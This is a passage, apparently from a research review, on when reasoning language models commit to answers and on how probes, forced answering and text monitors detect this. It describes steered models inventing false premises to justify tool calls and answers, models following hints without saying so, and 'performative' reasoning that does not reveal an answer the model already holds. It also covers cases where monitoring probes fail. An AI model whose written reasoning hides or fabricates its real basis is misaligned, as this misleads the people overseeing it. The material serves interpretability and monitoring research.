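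Wang and Zhu interpret the gap as knowledge that the model has but can't express. A simpler explanation is that the model hasn't solved the problem yet. Each continuation can finish the solution, so a model that nearly always solves a problem will do well from any prefix, including an empty one. Their results show that the outcome was often settled early, but not that the answer was already in the activations. They also count the model as committed from the first test point where enough continuations are correct, even if fewer are correct later. On the same math problems, agreement among Qwen3-32B's continuations fell from 81% halfway through the trace to 68% near the end.

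A forced answer can also come from the prompt instead of the reasoning. *Self-Commitment Latency* leaves the full prompt available to the model, including any hint about the answer, so an early match with the final answer shows only that the model can give this answer with the hint available. A model may also ignore the instruction to answer immediately and keep calculating, so an apparently immediate answer includes more reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* excludes such cases.

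### A log-odds measure for yes-or-no answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, scored the possible answers directly. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct four numbers and asked whether their sum was even. The model had to fill in a five-line template with the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of the other two, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". In a second version, they reworded the prompt and the line labels, and in a third, they replaced "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative". In a fourth, they asked whether the first sum was larger than the second.

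At each position before the verdict, they computed the probability that the model would write each answer next. The score S of an answer is the logarithm of this probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If several wordings count as the same answer, their probabilities are added first. The measure is the difference between the two scores, called the log-odds:

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

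The logistic function turns δ into a probability of "yes" that ignores everything else the model might write. Suppose the model would write "Verdict: yes" next with probability 0.0008 and "Verdict: no" with probability 0.0001. Then δ is ln 8, or about 2.08, and the probability of "yes" is 89%, even though the model will almost certainly write neither sentence next. Scoring shares this weakness with forced answering. When Zhang and colleagues scored the bare answer words instead of the full final line, the preferred answer was the same in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the version of the task.

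They define three quantities:

- *Answer onset* is the first token at which a simple program can read the verdict from the text.
- *Commitment time* is the first position before onset where the preferred answer matches the final one, δ is at least 2 in size, and the preference never flips afterwards. A δ of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%.
- *Lead* is the number of tokens from commitment time to onset.

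Here is an invented trace for the numbers 7, 5, 4 and 8, in which δ changes only at the positions shown.

| Token | Text just written | δ | Probability of "yes" | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | the first line's label | 2.4 | 92% | yes |
| 14 | first sum, 12 | −0.8 | 31% | no |
| 24 | second sum, 12 | 1.1 | 75% | yes |
| 33 | total, 24 | 3.0 | 95% | yes |
| 38 | "even" | 6.0 | 99.8% | yes |
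| 42 | "Verdict: yes" | – | – | answer onset |

Token 5 passes the threshold, but the preference flips at token 14. The model prefers "yes" from token 24 until the end, but δ is still below 2 at token 24. Commitment time is therefore token 33, and the lead is 42 − 33 = 9 tokens. With a threshold of 1 the lead would be 18, and with a threshold of 5 it would be 4.

In the experiments, the mean lead was between 17 and 20 tokens in the three even-or-odd versions and 31 in the comparison of sums. The median in the even-or-odd versions was only 9 or 10 tokens, as a few long leads raised the mean. In a rerun with a more tightly controlled format, the mean lead fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens for the even-or-odd versions and 13.7 for the comparison.

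The template also limits what these leads show. The model writes "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, so a human reader knows the answer a few tokens before the program that defines onset can find it. A lead of three or four tokens may reflect only this gap. The comparison task is better evidence of an early preference because, in the main experiment, the model's preference became stable on average five or six tokens into the response, before it had worked out both sums.

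The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. Ten of the 64 comparison traces ended in a wrong answer, and in eight of those the model had committed to that answer an average of 19 tokens before giving it.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why restarting the model partway through a trace at temperature 0 cannot show when it committed to its answer. Token choice is deterministic at that setting, so the model repeats the rest of the trace and gives the same answer from every starting point. The test would therefore place commitment at the first token of every trace. The log-odds avoid this problem because they can change along a fixed trace.

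Commitment time can only be identified after the reasoning ends, because it depends on the preference not flipping later. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that could run live: stop as soon as the absolute value of δ is at least 2 and its sign has stayed the same for three positions. In the even-or-odd versions, the answer preferred at that point matched the final one 51% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. In the comparison task, it matched 95% of the time. Rules tuned to each version of the stricter rerun matched in 89% to 100% of new traces, but most of these rules did not stop until at least 65% of the way through.

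The team then trained linear probes to predict δ from activations in layer 21 of 36. When training and testing used the same version of the task, predicted and actual δ had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96. A probe trained on two of the even-or-odd versions and tested on the reworded prompt reached only 0.44, and rescaling the activations to match the new prompt didn't help. A probe trained on all three versions reached 0.95 on the reworded prompt, so one direction works for all of them, but training on two versions didn't find it. A monitor's probe may fail in the same way when the prompt's format changes.

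Because δ tends to grow as the response proceeds, a probe that seems to detect the model's preference might only be detecting how far the model has got through the template. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to put these two kinds of information into separate sets of numbers. On the original version, the network only partly separated them. The numbers meant for the preference predicted δ with a correlation of 0.94, but those meant for progress also predicted it, with a correlation of 0.72.

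They also tried steering the model towards one answer. At full strength, this moved δ by 0.12 on average, compared with a typical distance from a tie of 2.58. No final answer changed. The direction found by the probes carries information about the answer, but these tests give little reason to think it controls the answer.

### The commitment boundary

Longer reasoning has no template and often no short list of answers. Scalena and colleagues forced three open-weight models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems. They recorded the *step confidence* each time, the probability of the forced answer, judged by its first token. They call the sentence with the largest increase in step confidence the *commitment boundary*. If the confidence after successive sentences is 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90, the boundary is the fourth sentence.

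In gpt-oss-20b's traces on one set of math problems, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually became confident in one jump. In some traces, the model was confident in a different answer before the jump and later dropped it. These traces were longer, at 688 tokens compared with 306 for the others. After the boundary, confidence never fell below the midpoint between its level without reasoning and its level at the end.

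Where the boundary fell depended more on the model than on the problems. It came after 13% to 23% of the trace for Gemma 4, depending on the problem set, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The wording gave little indication of the boundary, since sentences that opened with "wait" or "but" were about as common after it as before.

Scalena and colleagues excluded traces in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and those in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Every remaining trace therefore contained a substantial rise in confidence, though not necessarily in one sentence. The excluded traces with a correct answer from the start may have had no boundary to find. The percentages therefore describe problems where reasoning helped, and they probably understate how early these models settle in general. The team also dropped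 traces where two different answers began with the same token, such as 49 and 420. This affected about 9% of traces overall but 57% of Gemma's on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems.

To test whether the text after the boundary matters, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by up to 5 and then forced an answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, damage before the boundary | Answer unchanged, damage after the boundary |
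|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Damage before the boundary did much more harm than damage after it, but location wasn't the only difference between the two conditions. When the damage came after the boundary, the model still had the intact first part, including the steps that led to the answer. For damage before the boundary, the team also removed the rest of the trace, so the model had no chance to correct the errors there. The results show that the first part is enough to produce the answer and that the model relies on it. They don't show that the later part has no influence, since 28% of the answers changed when half of the numbers in that part were wrong.

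### How often the answer changes

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also forced an answer after every sentence, but kept the problems the model could solve without reasoning. Across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

Many changes of answer lasted only a sentence or two before the model returned to its previous one. Datta and colleagues smoothed these out by counting a new answer only once the model had given it several times in a row. The results for Qwen3-4B depend a lot on the task and on the smoothing.

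| Task | Answer never changed | Never changed, smoothed | Changes per trace | Changes per trace, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 59% | 67% | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Numeric answer | 19% | 24% | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 63% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 99% | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Of these tasks, choosing a tool is the closest to what an agent does, and the reasoning almost never changed the model's choice. However, the model only had to pick one tool from a list, without filling in any details. On AIME 2026, a newer set of competition problems, the answer settled late, with only 16% of the reasoning coming after the last change, or 33% with smoothing.

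Reasoning can improve a model's accuracy even when it rarely changes the answer. When Datta and colleagues removed all the reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 60 on questions with numeric answers. The reasoning did not change most of the multiple-choice answers, but it corrected enough of the others to account for the 15-point difference.

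### Early commitment to a wrong answer

Wrong answers can be as stable as correct ones. *Settle* (2026), which trains a model to stop reasoning once its answer is stable, notes that its labels compare the model only with itself, so a consistently wrong answer also counts as stable. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Datta and colleagues measured 5.2% accuracy, yet about half of the reasoning came after the answer last changed. In *Concise-9B*, 59% of the reasoning in traces with wrong final answers came after the answer had stopped changing, compared with 65% to 67% in traces with correct ones.

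Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, measured premature commitment in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. For each multiple-choice question the model got wrong, they scored every option at the start and end of its reasoning and at three evenly spaced points between. They counted an error as premature commitment if the wrong option ranked first at the midpoint and at every later test point. On average across five sets of questions, 33.8% of errors met this definition.

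The wrong options led by very little. At the start, the correct option had an average score of 0.285 and the wrong one 0.268. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option was ahead by 0.285 to 0.266. These are averages over many questions, so the lead may have been larger in some of them, but coming first is still a weaker condition than the 88% that Zhang and colleagues required. With only five test points, the method could also miss a brief loss of first place.

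The commitment wasn't final either. Pan and colleagues replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one to measure how much the original supported each option. During the reasoning, the original image's support for the correct option rose from 0.036 to 0.074, while its support for the wrong one fell from 0.026 to 0.015. Then, without changing the written reasoning, they shifted some of the model's attention from the text to the relevant parts of the image while the model wrote its answer. This corrected 7% to 18% of the errors, depending on the set of questions, and made 1% to 3% of the correct answers wrong.

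Pan and colleagues looked only at traces that ended in errors, so their 33.8% isn't the chance that an early wrong preference will last. Estimating that chance would require counting all traces in which a wrong option was ahead early on, including those in which the model later corrected itself. Some evidence suggests that wrong answers are less firmly fixed than correct ones. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a trace partway through and has the model finish it again, and the original answer returns more often if it was correct.

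### Whether the remaining reasoning matters

The reasoning a model writes after its answer stops changing can still serve a purpose. Researchers find the last change by looking back from the end of the trace, so no change can follow it, even if later steps could have changed the answer. Suppose a model has an answer and then checks it five times, and each check has a 10% chance of finding an error and changing the answer. In 59% of traces, the checks find nothing. A researcher looking back at one of these traces would conclude that the model had committed to its answer before the first check, and would count all five checks as redundant. But if the model always skipped the checks, it would miss the errors in the other 41%.

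A fairer test uses stopping points chosen without looking at how the traces end. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a correct answer to a math problem and sampled four continuations from each. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the points. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and a few problems accounted for most of the loss. Further reasoning brought no benefit for these answers, but this doesn't provide a rule for stopping, because neither the model nor the monitor has the answer key.

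Traces that were still unfinished after 2,048 tokens benefited from more reasoning. Zhou and colleagues followed them up to 4,096 tokens and compared the same traces at the start and end of each 512-token interval. The accuracy of the forced answers rose by a total of 8.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. In a simple plot of accuracy against length, accuracy falls instead, because the model finishes easy problems early and only the hard ones remain. The same effect can distort any average over the traces still running, including the share that have settled.

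Later reasoning can also protect an answer without changing it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with false corrections, described earlier, the model usually recovered if it could continue reasoning. A trace without a false correction doesn't show this ability. Scalena and colleagues note that they measured only the effect on a forced answer, and that the text after the boundary may still affect the model's confidence or help it with follow-up questions.

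The remaining text could be a sound argument for the answer even if it had no effect on what the answer was. *Drop the Act* (2026) separates the question of whether a model keeps writing after its answer can be recovered from the question of whether the written steps support that answer. For example, a model asked to prove a theorem may have settled on the theorem being true from the first token but still have to write the whole proof.

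## Reading a decision before the first reasoning token

Forced answering at the start of a trace shows that a model can sometimes give its final answer before it has reasoned. A probe can look for that answer without interrupting the model, by reading the activations at the pre-generation position, the last position before the first reasoning token. The model has to process the prompt anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. A monitor that gets a reliable warning at this position can act before the model has generated any tokens.

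### Building the probe

Researchers run the model on many prompts and let it reason and answer. For each prompt, they save the activation at the prompt's last token, such as the colon in "Let's think step by step:", and label it with what the model finally did.

The labels have to describe what happens at the end of the trace. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found that features for detecting a behavior in text a model has already written are poor predictors of whether the behavior will appear later. Their probes, trained on future behavior, identified the most likely behavior from intermediate reasoning steps with 64% to 91% accuracy.

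One of the simplest probes uses a difference of means. Researchers average the activations of all the prompts that led to "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two prompts that led to "yes" have activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two that led to "no" have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so w is (3, −1). The probe scores a new activation by its cosine similarity with w, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A new activation of (4, 2) scores 0.71 and one of (1, 3) scores 0, so the probe ranks the first of these as more likely to end in "yes". A logistic probe, described earlier, instead adjusts its weights to fit the labels. Both kinds of probe must be tested on prompts that were not used to train them.

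All runs from the same prompt share one pre-generation activation, so they have to stay together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the probe could score well by recognizing prompts. Trying several dozen layers and reporting the one that did best on the test prompts will also make the result look somewhat better than it should.

### Yes-or-no answers

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained difference-of-means probes on five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models follow instructions and can reason step by step when asked, but have no special training in long reasoning. Each model answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a social action is acceptable, whether a statement about sports is plausible, and whether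 a conclusion follows from a short logic puzzle. The two options appeared in random order, so the probe could not succeed by predicting the letter A or B. Each task had 500 training and 500 test questions.

The table gives the range of AUROC over the five models and their average accuracy with and without reasoning.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
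|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 78% | 80% |
| Social actions | 0.993–0.998 | 86% | 86% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 72% | 82% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 69% | 78% |

The AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. These figures come from the best layer for each combination, so they are probably a little high.

Cox and colleagues say the results on logical deduction are weak because reasoning helps most there, which suggests that the models work out the answer during the trace. The results for individual models fit this explanation less well. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 percentage points from reasoning on logical deduction, more than any other model, yet its probe had the highest AUROC on that task, 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its probe had the lowest, 0.688. That model was right only 62% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%,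 so its answers may have been hard to predict because they were partly random.

On the anachronism questions, the probes detected more than the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 67% of these questions correctly after reasoning, yet the probe predicted the model's answers with an AUROC of 0.988. If half of the sentences contained an anachronism, a probe that detected only the correct answers would have scored between about 0.67 and 0.80. The activations must therefore have contained something close to the model's own answers, including the wrong ones.

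That judgement could still change. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each combination and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, this changed at most 20% of the answers. They then replaced the original reasoning with reasoning containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the probes were nearly perfect, this changed 52% to 78% of the answers. An answer that a probe can read before the reasoning starts may therefore still depend on the content of the reasoning.

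### Steering the answers

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations while the models wrote. On yes-or-no questions that the model had answered correctly, they pushed towards the opposite answer. For comparison, they also added random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to w. A large push in any direction can damage a model's reasoning, and a model that is guessing between two options changes its answer about half the time.

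In every combination, steering along w changed more answers than steering along the random vectors did. The difference was largest in the two biggest models, mainly because random vectors affected them less. The abstract of an earlier version, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reported that steering changed over 50% of answers, while the revised abstract says only that it "often" changes them.

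The models' reasoning changed as well. In one sports question, a model steered towards "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, in which the model invents a premise that supports the new answer. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. One model repeated from the prompt that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

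GPT-5-mini classified these traces. In a random sample of 200, it labeled 47 as having false premises that supported the conclusion, 40 as having true premises that did not support it, 108 as having false premises that did not support it, and five as sound. When it classified the same traces again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Over half of the sample had both faults, which suggests that steering often damaged the reasoning in general as well as changing the answer.

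Cox and colleagues argue that an answer that doesn't follow from the written reasoning must have come from something other than that reasoning. However, they added the vector at every position after the prompt, including the words of the final answer. The vector may therefore have made the model more likely to write "yes" at the end, whatever it had leaned towards at the start. They acknowledge this and suggest testing it by switching the vector off before the answer.

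Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, which, unlike the other models, was trained in long reasoning. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 on anachronisms, but on the remaining tasks it was considerably lower than for the other models. Even on anachronisms, steering changed barely more answers than random vectors did. They suggest that in reasoning models the answer depends more on the written trace. Their steering method may also have been too weak for this model.

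### Tool calls

An agent acts through tools, such as a search engine or a function that sends a message. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested how well a probe can predict whether a reasoning model will call a tool. They used Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks. In the first, When2Call, each example has a user's request and a list of available tools, which may be empty. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. The second, built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), combines simple requests that a tool can satisfy with requests that none of the available tools fit.

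Logistic probes at the pre-generation position reached an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The AUROC dropped sharply about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose close to 1 by the end. The model can't have lost the information, because the earlier activations were still available to it. Part of the drop may come from the probing method, since the pre-generation position always follows the same fixed text, while the 5% mark falls on a different word in each trace.

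The prediction made before the reasoning agreed with the one made at its end more than 80% of the time, and the later prediction matched the model's action almost perfectly. So the early prediction was usually correct, though in up to a fifth of cases it was for the opposite action.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models with the difference between the average activations for "tool" and "no tool" at the pre-generation position. They tested 100 new examples in each direction and report that steering changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the results at the highest steering strength they used.

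| Model and benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. This changed no decisions, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not only on its size.

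Steering worked less well when Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning. At the same strength, its four rates fell to between 18% and 29%. If the vector simply replaced a decision the model had already made, reasoning should make little difference. But the vector was active throughout the prompt and the response, so a longer response gave it more chances to influence the text, which could then influence the decision.

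When steering changed the model's decision, the written reasoning usually supported the new one. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it identified the same problem but concluded that it should set the volume to 100. In another example, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the model had a suitable search tool. When steered away from using it, the model questioned whether it needed the state's name, wrote nearly three times as much reasoning, and asked the user for more details.

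Two language models compared the steered and unsteered responses. On When2Call, their classifications matched for 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B's reasoning justified the call with invented facts, values or user intentions. Someone reading only the trace would have seen a reason for the call that was unrelated to its actual cause, the steering. Steering is an artificial cause, so these results don't show how often unsteered models justify an earlier choice in the same way.

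### Following a hint

A hint in the prompt gives a more natural test. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint could be an expert's opinion, an answer that the model had supposedly given already, or a tag in the prompt's formatting. They sorted the responses by comparing the two answers:

- *Motivated*: the model gives a different answer without the hint and switches to the hinted one.
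- *Aligned*: the model gives the hinted answer either way.
- *Resistant*: the model gives a different answer without the hint and keeps it.

For the expert and formatting hints, traces that mentioned the hint were removed, so most of the remaining traces gave no direct sign of its influence. Probes applied before the model began reasoning separated motivated responses from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, the questions and the type of hint.

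They also compared the probes with a text monitor, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano. They gave it the hinted prompt, the full trace and the answer, and asked whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Probes applied before the reasoning separated motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full trace, and probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, since they were trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same model's behavior, while GPT-5-nano had only a description of the hint and the response.

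Mirtaheri and Belkin's main probes were non-linear and usually did better than linear ones, especially before the reasoning began. One possible reason is that a motivated response requires the model to lean towards one option while the hint points to another, and neither option alone reveals the mismatch, as in the earlier example of two coin tosses.

On one set of questions, a probe on Qwen3-8B identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the beginning of the trace. Accuracy fell in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% at the end. The high accuracy at the beginning mostly shows that the model had read its prompt. To predict whether the model would follow the hint, a probe needed other information, such as how sure the model was of its own answer. A model that doesn't know the answer is more likely to accept a suggestion, so the probe may have detected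 only the model's uncertainty rather than a decision to follow the hint.

### Forecasts with several possible answers

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied models trained to forecast real events from news articles in the prompt. They used a probe on one of these models, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, to predict whether the model's forecast would be correct. At the end of the prompt, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.76. A probe that also read most of the reasoning did no better.

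This probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly, not which answer it will give. The model got 86% to 94% of forecasts right when the articles mentioned the correct answer, compared with 26% to 33% when they didn't. A probe could therefore predict success well by detecting that the prompt contains a strong candidate answer, even if the model hadn't yet chosen it.

Sarfati and colleagues used forced answering to see which answer a 32-billion-parameter version of the model would give before it had written any reasoning. For 67% of questions in the main test set, the forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning. The match rates were 64% and 56% on two sets of questions unlike the model's training data. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set.

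Sarfati and colleagues found that the model gave some probability to several candidates before reasoning, though they conclude that the forecast is "largely committed before reasoning begins". The reasoning made the leading candidate more probable on about two thirds of the questions. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and kept the same wrong answer 72% of the time. So the model usually kept the answer it leaned toward before reasoning, but it could still change to another. A monitor could report this leaning as a set of probabilities over the candidates.

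Sarfati and colleagues also used the width of the spread. They trained a simple classifier to let the model answer immediately when the candidates' probabilities showed it was already confident. This cut the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47% and kept accuracy within about one percentage point of full reasoning.

### Decisions that form late

The clearest evidence against an early decision comes from *Why2Speak*, in which Mendi and Bent gave Qwen3-8B part of a group conversation and asked it to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking might help, for example, if the group had accepted a wrong fact. A probe at the pre-generation position predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.664, while a classifier that only counted the words of the prompt scored 0.631. Both scores varied across data splits by more than the gap between them. The probe stayed near 0.664 through three quarters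 of the reasoning and reached 0.976 only at the end.

Mendi and Bent fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B to give its decision without reasoning. At the end of the prompt, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a prediction from the prompt's words. The method can therefore find a decision at this position, though the test was easy because the next token was the decision.

Reasoning also changed the original model's behavior. When the model had to decide at once, it spoke on 99% of the occasions when it should have stayed silent. When it could reason first, it spoke on 23% of them. Its immediate choice therefore did not predict what it would do after reasoning.

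The early activations were a better guide to the situation than to the choice the model would make about it. Before the reasoning began, the probe could tell which of five kinds of gap a conversation contained, such as a factual error or a missing definition, with 51% accuracy, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 34%.

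In Mendi and Bent's data, the moments that called for speaking came from specially written scenarios, while many silent moments came from ordinary background conversation. A probe trained on all the data could have achieved a high early score by learning to tell the two sources apart. Mendi and Bent avoided this error by comparing only similar conversations, and the early signal fell close to the text-only baseline.

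The result has limits. The measurements along the trace come from 196 cases. On complete conversations, there was a modest early signal beyond the text. The probes read one position at a time, so an attention probe might have found the decision somewhat earlier.

Longer reasoning can also make the outcome harder to predict from the prompt. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used linear probes to predict from the prompt whether GPT-OSS-20B's majority answer from five attempts at a problem would be correct. The AUROC was 0.78 at the model's low reasoning setting and 0.64 at the high one. A small neural network reached 0.76 at the high setting, so much of the information was still there in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

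### A choice, or only the kind of prompt

A probe at the pre-generation position can use only information from the prompt, so it gives every run from that prompt the same score. A high AUROC therefore shows that different prompts lead to different outcomes and that the probe can read this difference from the activations, but not that the model has made a choice.

Suppose half of the requests in a test have a suitable tool and half don't, and the model calls a tool in 95% of runs when one is suitable and in 5% when none is. A probe that detects only whether a suitable tool exists will predict the model's tool calls with an AUROC of 0.95. This is as high as most of Esakkiraja and colleagues' results, and their BFCL test contained both kinds of request. The probe could score this well even if the model always made its choice during the reasoning, as long as it nearly always made the same choice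 for the same kind of request.

Cox and colleagues accept a version of this interpretation. They doubt that a model has a feature that means "my answer is A". When they converted their probe directions into the words the model associates with them, the words for the anachronism task included general concepts such as "impossible". They call such a concept a pre-committed answer if it and the question together determine the answer. Under this definition, an activation that represents an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima as impossible already contains the answer, whether or not the model has used it.

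Whether the distinction matters depends on what a monitor is for. If it only has to predict which requests will lead to a tool call, recognizing the kind of request is enough, as long as the requests resemble those it was trained on. If it has to catch an agent that plans something harmful during an ordinary task, it needs to detect the plan itself, because most tasks of that kind end harmlessly.

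One way to separate the kind of request from the model's tendency to act is to keep the request the same and change something else, such as the available tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B. Requests for a review led to a tool call 4% of the time when the available tool was for writing, and 100% when it could submit the review, so the kind of request alone didn't determine the action. The kind of request was readable in early layers, while a state that controlled the call formed in later ones. Adding a vector at layer 24 made the model call a tool on requests that asked only for analysis, and subtracting it stopped calls on requests that asked for action. A model can therefore represent the kind of request first and a tendency to act later while processing a single prompt, and a probe might read either.

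Researchers can also look for cases where a model's action doesn't match what the situation calls for. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains one probe to predict whether a model needs a tool and another to predict whether it calls one. If the second probe is still accurate when a model needs a tool but doesn't call one, its predictions depend on more than whether the tool is needed.

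Comparing a probe with a text-based baseline can show that the probe adds little. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a probe could read a model's plans beyond its next choice between two actions. The probe scored 0.020, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's actual choice scored 0.195. The baseline had an advantage because it was given the choice, which isn't known in advance, but the result shows that the text can contain clues even to a target designed to be hard to guess.

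*Committed Before Reasoning* examined Qwen3-8B's activations as it answered the car-wash riddle described earlier. The paper used a language model trained to answer questions about activations, rather than repeating Cox and colleagues' probes. When asked whether Qwen3-8B was going to say "walk" or "drive", this reader answered "walk" for 17% of activations from unrelated prompts. For activations from just before Qwen3-8B stated its answer, it answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs. For activations from the very start of the response, it answered "walk" in 6 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk", too few to establish a difference from the 17%.

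The wording of the question affected how often the reader identified the answer. In a check on activations that included the stated answer "walk", the reader identified it in 11 of 16 runs when the question named both options, and in 2 of 16 when the question was what answer the model would give.

Six of the 22 runs ended in the correct answer, "drive". In five of them, the reader still chose "walk" just before the answer appeared. Six runs are weak evidence, but we would expect this result if the reader had picked up the riddle's pull towards "walk" rather than the answer the model was about to give.

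## Following a decision through the trace

A probe at the pre-generation position gives one prediction per prompt. Researchers apply a probe at many later positions and plot its predictions along the trace to see when a decision forms. If the curve is high from the start, the answer was detectable before the model wrote its reasoning. If it rises late, either the model reached its answer late or the probe couldn't detect it sooner.

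### Choosing what to read

Answers are usually easiest to read in the middle and later layers. Boppana and colleagues trained a separate probe on every layer of DeepSeek-R1 and could read its answers from about layer 20 to layer 60. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got their best results between the middle and the last layer, and used layer 48 of 64 for Qwen3-32B.

The model computes an activation at every token anyway, so a monitor can read all of them. Storing them to train the probe is harder. Xu and colleagues kept only 5% of the tokens from Qwen3-32B's training traces, which still left 2.4 million activations of 5,120 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that is about 25 gigabytes per layer.

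Traces differ in length, so researchers also have to choose how to line them up. They can compare readings at the same fraction of each trace, such as 20%, but a live monitor can't locate that point until the trace ends. They can also compare readings at the same token count, but then the later averages cover only the harder questions, as in Zhou and colleagues' plot of accuracy against length.

A probe can read one position or the whole prefix. Boppana and colleagues' attention probes read the whole prefix, and training on random prefixes kept them from relying on the end of the trace. If hard questions lead to both long traces and wrong answers, a probe could also predict errors from the length of the text alone. Training on random prefixes makes length a weaker clue, because a short prefix can come from a long trace, but length still carries some information because a long prefix can only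 come from a long trace.

### Recall questions and harder questions

Boppana and colleagues compared how well an attention probe, forced answering and a text monitor predicted a model's final answer from the same prefixes. They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and tested them on 528 other questions from that set and 157 from GPQA-Diamond, all with four options. The target was the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct.

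On MMLU-Redux, the best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe that read one position at the same layer reached 32%, barely above chance. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model represents the answer it is leaning toward at particular tokens, not at every token. The linear probe used training settings chosen for the attention probe, so settings chosen for the linear probe might have narrowed the gap. The single-position probes that predicted answers and tool calls before the reasoning began had an easier task, because they always read the same place in the prompt.

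On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were well above chance from the beginning of the trace, while the text monitor lagged behind and then caught up. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern *performative reasoning*: the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding, although its answer can already be read with high confidence. They don't mean that the model is deceiving anyone. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, which puts little pressure on the model to state its answer early.

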